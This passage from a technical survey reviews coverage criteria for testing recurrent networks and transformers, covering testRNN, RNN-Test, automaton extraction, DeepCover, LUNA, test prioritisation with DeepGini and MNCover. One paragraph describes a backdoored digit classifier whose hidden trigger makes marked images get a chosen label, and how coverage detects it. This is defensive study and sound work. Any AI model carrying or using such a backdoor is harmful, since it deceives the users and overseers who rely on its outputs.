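The revised paper tests four LSTM networks. One classifies handwritten digits, one labels film reviews as positive or negative, one predicts a molecule's lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat), and one recognises human actions in video. Starting from 200 training inputs ("seeds"), the tool makes altered copies. It adds random noise to images and video frames, and replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words in reviews. For molecules, it rewrites the text code as a different one that describes the same molecule.

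A failure is an altered input that stays within a set distance of its seed but gets a different class. But deleting a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, in which case the new class may be correct. The lipophilicity network outputs a number instead of a class, so it's unclear what counts as a failure there.

The tool can alter seeds at random or use a targeted search. The targeted search takes the test closest to covering a missing unit, makes random variants of it, keeps the closest ones and repeats. This reversed a decision in the 2019 tool paper, where Huang and colleagues had avoided using the criteria as targets to prevent "gaming against criteria". The table gives averages over five runs.

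| Network | Search | Tests | Failures | Seeds with a failure | BC | SC | TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random | 10,000 | 226 | 18 | 57% | 52% | 66% |
| Digits | Targeted | 10,000 | 244 | 32 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Film reviews | Random | 10,000 | 308 | 88 | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| Film reviews | Targeted | 10,000 | 367 | 97 | 100% | 58% | 82% |
| Lipophilicity | Random | 2,000 | 812 | 190 | 95% | 100% | 91% |
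| Lipophilicity | Targeted | 2,000 | 834 | 194 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Video | Random | 10,000 | 3,613 | 112 | 82% | 90% | 31% |
| Video | Targeted | 10,000 | 4,201 | 156 | 100% | 100% | 66% |

This is a better comparison than DeepStellar's six-hour runs, because both searches produce the same number of tests and the paper reports how many different seeds led to a failure. The targeted search found more failures on all four networks, but the gains were much smaller than the coverage scores suggest. On digits, SC nearly doubled while failures rose by 8%. On the other networks, failures rose by 3% to 19%. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so the smaller gains could be noise.

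The number of seeds with a failure rose more, from 18 to 32 on digits and from 112 to 156 on video, which suggests that the targeted search spreads its effort more widely. However, its failures on these two networks were further from their seeds on average (1.50 against 1.18 on digits), and larger changes are more likely to alter the answer.

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepStellar and testRNN on the digit classifier with 100 seeds and 100,000 tests each. DeepStellar found 1,588 failures when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. testRNN found 1,778 with random changes and 1,830 with targeted ones. Since testRNN's random changes found more failures than either form of DeepStellar's guidance, the way each tool alters images probably matters more than the coverage it measures. In DeepStellar's own experiment, state guidance had easily beaten random testing.

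In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used TC as a common stopping point for comparing two lipophilicity networks, generating tests for each until it reached 95%. On one network, 37.1% of the tests were failures, and on the other 1.0%. They propose choosing the network with fewer failures, which is a reasonable use of the score. But a tester can learn almost nothing from a TC of 95% about how often a network fails, since the failure rates differed so much at the same coverage.

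The criteria respond to variety in the inputs. With 5,000 digit tests in each case, BC was 10% when the seeds came from a single class and 95% when they came from all ten, while NC rose only from 93% to 100%. The criteria also respond a little to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training so that the network gives any marked image a chosen label. On a network with the backdoor, ordinary test images of one class added nothing to the SC of the training data, while marked images raised it from 18% to 25%, or two more of the 28 rows. On a clean network, the marked images left SC unchanged.

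The suite-size effect is easy to see in Berthier and colleagues' example run, which applied random changes to images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

| Tests | Failures | Failure rate | BC | SC | TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 149 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 366 | 18% | 33% | 24% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1,606 | 16% | 71% | 43% | 98% |

All three scores rose steadily while the failure rate stayed about the same. The 1,606 failures came from only 51 different images, or about 31 each. NC was already at 100% after the first 1,000 tests.

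### RNN-Test: largest units and memory ranges

Failures are easy to define for classifiers because the label either changes or it doesn't. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed *RNN-Test* to test both classifiers and networks that output text. Its criteria need no training data to set a normal range.

Hidden state coverage is based on the idea that the largest entry in a hidden state probably has the most influence on the prediction. A hidden unit at a given step and layer counts as covered if it has been the largest in its vector:

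HSC(T) = |{(t, l, j) : unit j is the largest in layer l at step t for some x in T}| / (steps · layers · units)

In the five-step example, the largest units are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the test covers 5 of 15 positions, or 33.3%. Any other single test would score the same, because each vector has exactly one largest entry (ignoring ties). With 200 units per vector, 25 tests could cover at most 12.5% of positions.

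The formula above is the most sensible reading of the definition. The printed formula also multiplies the denominator by the number of inputs in the batch. Taken literally, it always gives 1 divided by the number of units, regardless of the tests.

Cell state coverage uses tanh to map each entry of the cell state to a value between −1 and 1, and divides that range into five sections. A cell value of 1.5 becomes 0.91, which falls into the top section if the sections are equal. The tester records which sections the tests reach. Most values lie near the middle, and Guo, Zhao and colleagues expect more unusual behaviour in the outer sections, which are rarely reached. Here too the printed formula fits the description poorly, because it gives the share of all values in each section. Those shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls.

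The user still has to choose where to cut the range, and Guo, Zhao and colleagues list this choice among the things that affect their results.

To find failures, RNN-Test changes the input along a gradient. It raises the previous hidden state and the current cell state while lowering the current hidden state, although the three tend to rise together in normal operation. It also raises units that are close to being covered. For text, it replaces a single word or character with the nearest valid one.

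Guo, Zhao and colleagues tried this on a language model with 25 sentences, a spelling corrector with 160 misspelt sentences, and the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with 20 recordings. For the spelling corrector and speech recogniser, they counted an attempt as successful if the output got worse, a much weaker condition than requiring a wrong class.

| Method | Spelling corrector | DeepSpeech |
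|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| NC guidance only | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Hidden state coverage only | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Cell state coverage only | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| Full search with hidden state coverage | 73.6% | 100% |
| Full search with cell state coverage | 76.4% | 100% |

Both new criteria guide the search better than NC. On the language model, NC guidance produced no altered inputs. Guo, Zhao and colleagues treated each of the model's two layers at each of ten steps as one neuron, and at most four inputs were enough to cover all 20 neurons.

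The case for coverage is weaker when the comparison is with random changes. On speech, hidden state coverage alone did no better than random changes, and cell state coverage did better by only about three recordings out of 20. The full search did far better, but the published tables include no run of it without coverage, so they don't show how much coverage contributes. When Guo, Zhao and colleagues added either criterion to a standard gradient attack on DeepSpeech, the attack's success rate stayed at 90%.

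On a digit classifier, RNN-Test produced failures from 348 of 500 images using hidden state coverage and from 279 using cell state coverage. Guo, Zhao and colleagues compared these results with an earlier version of the testRNN paper, which reported 26 failures in 2,000 tests with random changes and 63 with targeted changes. But they copied those figures rather than running testRNN on their own network, and a gradient search uses far more information than random changes do.

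They also checked whether higher coverage went with a larger drop in the model's performance, and found weak positive or even negative correlations on the three text and speech models, though they don't print the figures. With equal numbers of inputs, the methods' coverage values were mostly within 5% of one another, even where their success rates differed widely. They recommend using coverage to guide the search, and giving more weight to the model's performance when judging a testing method.

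## Extracting state machines from networks and using them for coverage

A finite automaton can be used to predict a recurrent network's answer, unlike DeepStellar's abstract states, which only record the states the network has visited. The automaton has a fixed set of states, including a start state and some accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a fixed table, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

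An automaton with four states can check that a string of 0s and 1s does not contain 000. The states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or has already broken the rule. Each state has one transition for 0 and one for 1, making eight in total. If a network gives the same answer as this automaton on every string, covering the automaton amounts to covering the network, and the tester knows in advance that there are at most four states and eight transitions to cover.

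A single string, 10100100001, is still enough for full coverage because it makes all eight moves. The network rejects this string, so the test doesn't show whether the network accepts any valid string. A tester with a perfect automaton could also skip the tests and compare the automaton with the rule directly. Coverage is more useful when the automaton is approximate, but then the tester needs to know how far to trust the automaton.

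### Grouping hidden states

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a grid like DeepStellar's but without PCA, so N neurons with q intervals each give q^N regions. Their program starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, notes which region the network enters, and repeats this from each new region until it finds no more. The first hidden state to reach a region represents the whole region. A standard procedure then merges states that behave alike.

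Different values of q give different automata. Omlin and Giles tried values from 2 to 10 and recommended the smallest automaton that classified all the training strings correctly. In their test on a language that needs ten states, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.59% of random strings with 1,000 symbols, while the chosen automata misclassified 0.02%. This accuracy is excellent for recovering the language but a defect for testing, because the automata don't reproduce most of the failures a tester is looking for.

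Without PCA, the grid also grows much faster. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested the method with q = 2 on networks whose grids had at least 2⁵⁰ regions. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states, and could process almost none of the 1,000-symbol strings.

### Queries and counterexamples

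Weiss and colleagues proposed a different method, based on L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

Suppose a network has learned the rule about 000. L* first tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns 000 as a counterexample. L* then takes the prefixes of 000 and checks whether the network accepts them when more symbols are appended.

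| String so far | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states. To find the transitions, L* adds one symbol to each string and looks for the matching row. For example, the row for 001 has three acceptances, like the row for the empty string, so reading a 1 after two 0s leads back to the start state.

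Now suppose a fault makes the network reset after a violation as soon as it reads a 1, so that it accepts 0001, 00010 and 000100. The row for 0001 then matches the row for the empty string, and the fault is visible in the automaton as a move from the "rule broken" state back to the start.

The equivalence query is difficult because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second automaton, built from regions of the hidden-state space, starting with one. Their program walks through both automata in parallel. When the proposed automaton and the network disagree on a string, that string is a counterexample. When one region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, the program runs strings through the network that should tell the two states apart. This produces either a counterexample or a reason to split the region. Every counterexample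 is therefore genuine, but the two automata can agree and still differ from the network.

The method worked well on small languages. In 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the intended automaton 36 times.

### Networks that fit no small automaton

Balanced parentheses are harder, since no finite automaton can follow unlimited nesting. An automaton that handles nesting up to depth d needs d + 2 states. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on strings with up to 11 levels and limited the extraction to 400 seconds. Each counterexample extended the automaton by one level, up to eight, and the final automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton reached depth two and agreed on 87.12%. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly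 accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

Extraction worked less well on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction soon found strings that it wrongly accepted, such as "25.net". After 178 seconds L* proposed a 134-state automaton, which did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the extraction then ran out of time. For other networks the automata grew beyond 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the email network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

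So the search for an automaton found failures even where the automaton was useless. A tester could use the counterexamples directly, without computing any coverage. Extraction is also slower and produces larger automata for networks with messier behaviour, which are the ones that most need testing.

### Weighted automata for text

L* queries every state with every symbol, which is easy with two symbols and hopeless with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use weighted automata instead. They record the class probabilities that the network outputs after every word and cluster these into abstract states. Each word w then gets a matrix E(w) with the probabilities of moving from one abstract state to another when the network reads w. The automaton's output for a text is a product:

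output(w₁ … wₙ) = I · E(w₁) · E(w₂) ⋯ E(wₙ) · F

Here I marks the starting state, and F holds the average class probabilities of each abstract state.

Most words are too rare to fill their transition matrices. A news dataset called QC has 20,317 different words and 205,927 words in total. Wei and colleagues estimate from the usual distribution of word frequencies that half of the vocabulary appears no more than about twice, so most rows in those words' matrices are empty. They fill an empty row partly with the behaviour of similar abstract states and partly by assuming that the word leaves the state unchanged. They also give every word a fixed probability of leaving the state unchanged, to preserve some memory of earlier words.

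In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), such automata agreed with their networks on 84% of texts in QC and 94% in another dataset, Toxic. A simpler automaton that filled empty rows with equal probabilities agreed on 60% and 86%. Disagreement on 16% of QC texts is still a lot for a tester looking for rare failures, and the filled rows are guesses about transitions that nobody has seen the network make. With only ten abstract states, QC would have 203,170 combinations of state and word, about one for every word of running text in the dataset, so a coverage score over these combinations would mostly measure how much text the tester had collected.

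### DeepCover: clusters as a state machine

Golshanrad and Faghih built DeepCover specifically for testing. They record hidden states on the training data as DeepStellar does, but group them with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Each cluster is one abstract state. A test can also create a new abstract state if its hidden state lies too far from the centre of a cluster at the edge.

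Unlike an automaton from L*, DeepCover's machine can't run without the network. The network still computes every hidden state and every output, and the machine only labels the clusters that it passes through. The two therefore can't disagree, and Golshanrad and Faghih need another way to judge quality. They look at the final states, meaning the clusters in which at least one training input ended. Purity is the share of training inputs whose predicted class is the most common one in the cluster where they ended. Richness is the average number of training inputs per final state. These combine into a single score:

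Goodness = Purity¹⁰ × Richness

The tenth power heavily penalises mixed clusters. A further measure, Scale, divides the number of final states by the number of classes.

Golshanrad and Faghih tested networks that classify handwritten digits or eight spoken commands. For the digit LSTM, DeepCover produced 25 abstract states with a Purity of 93%, while DeepStellar's grid produced 655 with 76%. For the speech LSTM, the grid produced 187,660 abstract states and DeepCover 25. The small machines are much easier to inspect, but they also blur the network. A Purity of 93% means that 7% of the training digits end in a cluster dominated by another predicted class. The network itself misclassifies fewer than 5%, so the machine confuses more digits than the network does. (Weiss and colleagues had also tried k-means, with up to 100 clusters. On the email network it gave an automaton that rejected everything.)

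DeepCover's six coverage criteria depend only on the abstract states where inputs end. In this made-up example, the training data produced six abstract states, A to F. Training inputs ended in D (99 labelled "yes"), E (49 "no" and 9 "yes") and F (19 "no"). Of four tests, one ends in D as "yes", one in E as "yes", one in B as "no", and one in a new state as "no".

| Criterion | What it measures | Score |
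|---|---|---|
| New final state coverage | share of A, B and C in which a test ends | 33.3% |
| Out-of-boundary final state coverage | number of new states in which a test ends | 1 |
| Basic final state coverage | share of D, E and F in which a test ends | 66.7% |
| Basic label and final state coverage | the same for the four pairs of state and label | 50% |
| Weighted basic label and final state coverage | the same, with pairs weighted by their training inputs | 61.4% |
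| Weighted label and final state coverage | sum of 1/(training inputs + 1) over the pairs that tests reach | 2.11 |

Two of the six criteria have no maximum, because tests can keep creating new states. New final state coverage can have too few states to cover. For the digit LSTM, a Scale of 2.4 with ten classes makes 24 of the 25 abstract states final, which leaves one state to cover, so the score is either 0% or 100%. For both speech networks, the published figures imply that every abstract state is final, so the formula divides by zero. Golshanrad and Faghih still report a significant result for this criterion on both networks, so it's unclear what they measured.

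### What DeepCover's statistical test measures

To validate the criteria, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 altered inputs each, for example by rotating digits or adding noise to speech. They counted a misclassification as a failure. For each criterion, they compared the network's accuracy on whole suites with its accuracy on only the tests that reached the area the criterion covers, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution.

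Five criteria gave a significant difference in all ten combinations of network and machine. Three were from DeepCover (new final state coverage and the two basic criteria that include labels), and the other two were DeepStellar's transition criteria.

Golshanrad and Faghih present this as statistical proof that coverage is related to the error rate, but the experiment never compares suites with high and low coverage. It shows that accuracy in the covered area differs from overall accuracy, which could mean higher or lower. It may not even show that the average differs, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also detects differences in spread, and the accuracy of a subset varies more from suite to suite than that of the whole suite. If only 20 tests in each suite reached an area, their accuracy could only be a multiple of 5%, and the test would probably find a difference even if failures were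 equally common everywhere.

### Predicting failures at run time

DeepCover's other use has better evidence. Golshanrad and Faghih train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, to predict whether the network's answer to an input is wrong. The tree uses six measurements from the machine:

- the share of training inputs ending in the same abstract state that got the same predicted class
- the number of those inputs
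- the number of transitions that never occurred in training
- the number of new abstract states
- the probability of the whole path through the machine
- the average probability of its transitions

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.87 and 0.93 with DeepCover's machines and between 0.79 and 0.87 with DeepStellar's grids. This is direct evidence that the machine helps to identify failures.

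However, the path through the machine contributes little to the tree's predictions. The first two measurements, which concern only the state where the input ends, account for 91% of the tree's predictive information, while the probability of the whole path accounts for 0.6%. In effect, the tree checks whether training inputs that ended in the same place got the same answer, and a tester could do this without a state machine. The tree also needs labelled failures to learn from, which Golshanrad and Faghih acknowledge are hard to collect. They compare it only with DeepStellar's grids, so their results don't show whether it beats the network's own confidence in its answer. They didn't test it on text tasks.

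### Transformers and language models

A transformer has no chain of states like a recurrent network's, because attention can draw on every earlier token. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first simulates the transformer with a model that does have states, and then extracts an automaton from that model. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that this automaton reflects the intermediate model. They apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer, using the last vector before its output as the state.

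They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of seven small languages, they recovered the intended machine in all three runs, and for a sixth in two of three. The seventh was Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, which the transformers hadn't learned even though its automaton has only two states. Their accuracy on the last ten symbols was 46%, and the extraction produced a large automaton that agreed with them only 50% of the time. The size of the extracted machine therefore depends on what the network has learned, even when the task is simple.

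Large language models are far too large for exact extraction. Llama-7b has 131,072 hidden values per token across its 32 layers. *LUNA* applies PCA to the hidden values, then groups the results into abstract states with either a grid or clustering. It models the transitions between these states with either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model, which adds a second layer of unobserved states. To detect false answers, it gives each abstract state the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it, then averages these values over the states that a new answer visits. To detect unusual or adversarial inputs, it uses the transition probabilities.

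The *LUNA* experiments covered three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and 180 settings. Depending on the task, normal and abnormal inputs produced significantly different transition probabilities in only 20% to 64% of the settings. Even among those settings, the average AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. The best AUC was 0.90, for detecting wrong code on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, but luck probably contributed, because this was the best of many settings on a small dataset. The plain Markov chain gave all the top results, so the more elaborate model didn't help.

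*LUNA* also includes a measure called coverage, which evaluates the abstract model rather than a test suite. It counts the states and transitions in the test data that never appeared in training, and a high count means the abstract model is incomplete. DeepCover's out-of-boundary criterion counts nearly the same thing, but there a higher count raises the test suite's score. As with DeepStellar's boundary coverage on a fine grid, an input that raises the score may only have exposed a gap in the abstract model.

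## Choosing failing tests for recurrent and text models: coverage against simpler scores

A tester with a million unlabelled reviews and money for 500 labels has to choose which reviews to label first. This task, called test prioritisation, is a fair way to evaluate coverage because it allows comparison with scores that take less computation. A failure here is an input that the classifier labels wrongly.

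### Failures found within a budget

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as ranking a large set of inputs, without seeing any labels, so that the first B contain as many failures as possible. Any ranking has to beat random choice. One transformer in the experiments classifies IMDB film reviews with 75.46% accuracy, so labelling 100 randomly chosen reviews would reveal about 25 failures. Another sorts news articles with 90.30% accuracy, so labelling 100 randomly chosen articles would reveal about ten.

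To avoid picking one budget, many studies report the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n inputs with k failures at positions o₁ to oₖ in the ranking, it is

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ) / (k · n) + 1 / (2n)

This score is roughly 100% minus the average position of a failure, measured as a percentage of the list's length. A random order scores 50% on average, and reversing a ranking that scores 70% gives 30%. A perfect ranking scores below 100% because the failures themselves take up places in the list. If a fifth of the inputs fail, the best possible score is 90%.

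### Uncertainty and distance

*DeepGini* uses only the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its labels. If these are p₁ to p_C for an input x, the score is

DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_C²)

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities would differ. An even split between two labels gives 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.18. The tester checks the inputs with the highest scores first.

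The other main rival, surprise adequacy, measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Its distance-based version (DSA) uses an input's values in one or a few hidden layers to find the distance to the nearest training input with the same predicted label. It then divides this by the distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different label. A high ratio means the input is far from its own class relative to the gap between classes.

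### Ten reviews

In this made-up example, a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the tester tracks seven neurons. The coverage ranking starts with the review that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the review that activates the most neurons not yet activated.

| Review | Neurons activated | Rank by coverage gain | Probability of predicted label | DeepGini | Rank by DeepGini | Answer |
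|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 8 | right |
| B | 1, 2 | tied | 0.55 | 0.495 | 1 | wrong |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 7 | right |
| D | 2, 3 | tied | 0.70 | 0.420 | 3 | right |
| E | 1, 7 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 6 | right |
| F | 1, 3 | tied | 0.60 | 0.480 | 2 | wrong |
| G | 2, 4 | tied | 0.99 | 0.020 | 10 | right |
| H | 3, 4 | tied | 0.80 | 0.320 | 5 | right |
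| I | 1, 4 | tied | 0.97 | 0.058 | 9 | wrong |
| J | 1, 2 | tied | 0.75 | 0.375 | 4 | right |

If only three reviews can be labeled, DeepGini finds two failures, coverage finds none, and random choice finds 0.9 on average. Over the whole list, DeepGini's APFD is 65%. Coverage averages 35%, because it puts three correct answers first and leaves the other seven reviews in random order. DeepGini ranks review I ninth even though it is a failure, because the network assigns 97% probability to the wrong answer.

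### Why coverage gain runs out

Reviews A, C and E together activate all seven neurons, so none of the other seven reviews can increase coverage. Ranking those reviews by how many neurons each activates doesn't help here, since they all activate two.

The same thing happens on real data. In *DeepGini*'s 2019 experiments, which used only image classifiers, 22 of 10,000 digit images reached the same neuron coverage (NC) as the whole set at a threshold of 0.75. For top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) with k = 1, 86 images were enough. The coverage ranking then gives no order for the other 99% of the images.

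Finer units avoid this but create a different problem. With 1,000 sections per neuron, k-multisection coverage (KMNC) needed 8,814 of the 10,000 images to reach its maximum. Nearly every image adds a section somewhere, so adding one is hardly a sign of failure. That ranking took about nine and a half hours and scored 59.9%, against 98.4% for DeepGini in under half a second. (These scores are rescaled so that the best possible ranking gets 100%.)

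The same experiments gave TKNC a score of 2.3%, which is hard to believe. If 86 images come first and the rest follow in random order, the score has to be close to 50%. Something other than coverage, perhaps the order of the images in the file, must have determined the order of the tied images.

### The 2022 contest on film reviews

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code and added a text task. (This is a different Weiss from the one who extracted automata.) They trained 100 models for each of four tasks and compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings, 24 of them based on neuron coverage. The text model was a transformer that classified IMDB reviews as positive or negative with about 84% accuracy.

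Weiss and Tonella also changed the harder test set, using corrupted inputs in place of the adversarial images added in the 2019 experiments. Adversarial attacks usually change an image only until a wrong label narrowly wins. This leaves the output close to a tie, and DeepGini gives such outputs high scores. For the reviews, Weiss and Tonella imitated bad autocompletion, bad autocorrection, clumsy synonyms and typing errors.

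| Ranking | APFD, ordinary reviews | APFD, with corrupted reviews added | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 73.5% | 68.9% | 3 s |
| DSA | 66.2% | 65.2% | 43 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60.4% | 56.6% | 364 s |
| Boundary coverage (NBC) | 60.1% | 54.0% | 34 s |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 51.4% | 50.0% | 20 s |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 33 s |
| Upper-boundary coverage (SNAC) | 51.3% | 50.0% | 34 s |
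| NC, threshold 0.75 | 26.5% | 30.8% | 19 s |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the model repeatedly, 200 times here, with random units switched off, and measures how often the label changes. A perfect ranking of the ordinary reviews would score about 92%, so DeepGini's score is a little over halfway between those of a random order and a perfect ranking.

Three of the five coverage rankings are no better than chance, and NC, at 26.5%, is far worse. On this model, NC did carry information about failures, but in the opposite direction from what coverage testing assumes. The reverse ranking, which starts with the reviews that activate the fewest neurons, would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini, and 69.2% with the corrupted reviews, slightly more than DeepGini. NBC fits the same pattern, since its advantage over SNAC can come only from outputs below the training range. A plausible explanation is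 that clear evidence for one label raises the outputs of many neurons, while a review the model can't interpret leaves them low.

Reversed NC is unsuitable as a general method, though. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, NC scored 48.6%, so reversing it gains almost nothing. A tester would need labelled failures to find out which direction works, but the score is meant to help find those failures.

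Weiss and Tonella also found that simpler uncertainty scores did as well as DeepGini, including one that just subtracts the highest probability from 1. The image results support this, but the film reviews add no evidence. With two labels, DeepGini, entropy, the highest probability and the gap between the two probabilities all depend on one number, so they rank the reviews in the same order. All four got 73.52%.

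### Does coverage at least add diversity?

A defender of coverage can object that counting mispredictions is the wrong way to compare selection methods. The most uncertain inputs may all be versions of one mistake, and a tester learns more from ten different faults than from a hundred copies of one. *DeepGD* (2023) argues that misprediction counts mislead because many mispredictions have the same root cause. It therefore compares selection methods by the faults they find, with budgets of 100, 300 and 500 inputs.

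The objection is a good one, and the film-review results don't fully answer it. APFD, as Weiss and Tonella used it, treats every misclassified review as a separate fault, so variety doesn't raise a ranking's score. A ranking that found one example each of 20 faults could score lower than one that found 50 examples of the same fault. Weiss and Tonella left diversity to future work.

But this is an argument for diversity, and it's much less clear that neuron coverage provides it. Weiss and Tonella ran most coverage criteria in two versions. One ranks each input by its own coverage, and the other, which is meant to produce variety, favours inputs that add new coverage. On the ordinary reviews, NC scored 26.53% with the first version and 26.55% with the second, and NBC scored 60.09% and 60.08%. One would expect scores this close if inputs stopped adding new coverage almost immediately.

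Diversity is more likely to help when the selected inputs are used for retraining, since a model should learn more from varied examples. Weiss and Tonella added the top-ranked inputs to the training data, retrained, and compared the accuracy with what they got by adding the same number of random inputs. The figures below are for corrupted inputs and give the difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points.

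| Ranking | Digits | Clothes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, own coverage | −0.86 | −0.62 | −0.78 |
| NC, added coverage | +0.03 | +0.33 | −0.64 |
| NBC, own coverage | −1.05 | −0.93 | +0.28 |
| NBC, added coverage | +0.26 | +0.71 | +0.31 |
| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.37 |
| DSA | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.48 |

On images, the defenders of coverage are partly right. Favouring tests that add new coverage made both criteria slightly better than random choice, when they had been worse. DeepGini and DSA still gained more, though neither tries to choose varied tests. On the film reviews, the two versions of each criterion barely differ, and retraining with NC's choices gave worse results than retraining with random ones. All the gains on text are under half a point, so the choice of ranking hardly matters there.

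testRNN's targeted search did spread its failures over more starting inputs than random changes did, but that tool created new inputs and could keep aiming at uncovered units. A tester who ranks an existing pile of reviews has no such option.

### Looking inside without counting units

These experiments are now dated, and they used small models and only one text task. Newer work mostly tries to catch the errors that uncertainty scores miss, such as review I in the example. Liu and colleagues save copies of the model during training and measure how much the predicted probabilities for an input vary across up to 30 of them. They add a term for the gap between the final model's top two labels. An input whose answer kept changing during training ranks high even if the final model is fairly sure of it. They tested the method on two text datasets, IMDB and AG News, each with a transformer and a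 convolutional network, and on five image datasets. With a budget of 500, they report gains of 4.9% to 20.6% over competing methods on a measure of early fault discovery. The method needs the saved copies, so it suits the team that trained the model better than an outside tester.

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine uncertainty with distance. For each class, they measure how far an input's values in the second-to-last layer lie from nearby training inputs of that class. From these distances they compute how strongly another class competes with the predicted one, and how well the training data support the predicted class. Review I could have little competition from another class and still have unusually weak support from the training data. They compared the method with 23 others, including NC and KMNC, on six combinations of model and dataset covering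 images and text, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. The method ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods, so an independent comparison may find smaller gains.

Li and colleagues use the network's internal behaviour, as coverage does, but they compare it with labelled training data instead of counting which parts of the network an input reaches. DeepCover's failure predictor for recurrent networks relied on much the same information.

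There is less evidence on recurrent networks, because Weiss and Tonella did not test any. Selection methods designed for these networks use the hidden state after every step. Small values in this state vector often accompany an uncertain output. The network probably treats two inputs similarly if their vectors change direction in similar ways, so a tester can skip one. The developers of such methods report that the methods find more failures than neuron coverage does, on both text and images. The methods account for both uncertainty and diversity, and they can rank any number of inputs because they have no units to cover.

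DeepGini needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't directly rank prompts for a model that writes free text. Coverage doesn't need such a list, and its units don't have to be neurons.

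## Mask Neuron Coverage and LeCov: counting attention in transformers

Attention weights fit the older criteria even less well than a transformer's neurons, which have one output per token. The weights don't belong to fixed units, because each attention head computes one for every pair of tokens. A head has 100 weights for a ten-token sentence and 10,000 for a 100-token sentence, so the number to count changes from one test to the next.

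Testers can avoid the problem by ignoring the weights. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying the older neuron criteria unchanged to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Mask Neuron Coverage (MNCover) and LeCov instead include criteria designed for attention.

### What MNCover counts

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, deal with varying length by giving every position in the input its own units, up to a fixed maximum. For BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, the maximum is 128 tokens. They count two kinds of neuron. A word-level neuron is one number in the hidden state at a given position and layer. An attention-level neuron is the weight that a given head assigns to a given pair of positions:

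αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the head computes from tokens i and j, and d is their length. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1 over all j. A high αᵢⱼ means the head's output for token i draws heavily on token j.

As in KMNC, the tester divides each neuron's training range into sections, here called bins. The unmasked score, Cover, is

Cover(T) = (W + λ · A) / (W_all + λ · A_all)

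W and A are the numbers of word-level and attention-level bins that the tests reach, W_all and A_all are the totals, and λ sets the weight given to attention. BERT has about 1.3 million word-level neurons (128 positions × 768 values × 13 layers) and 2.4 million attention-level ones. The paper's total of 0.1 million word-level neurons is a mistake. With ten bins per neuron and λ at 1, there are about 36 million bins, 65% of them attention-level.

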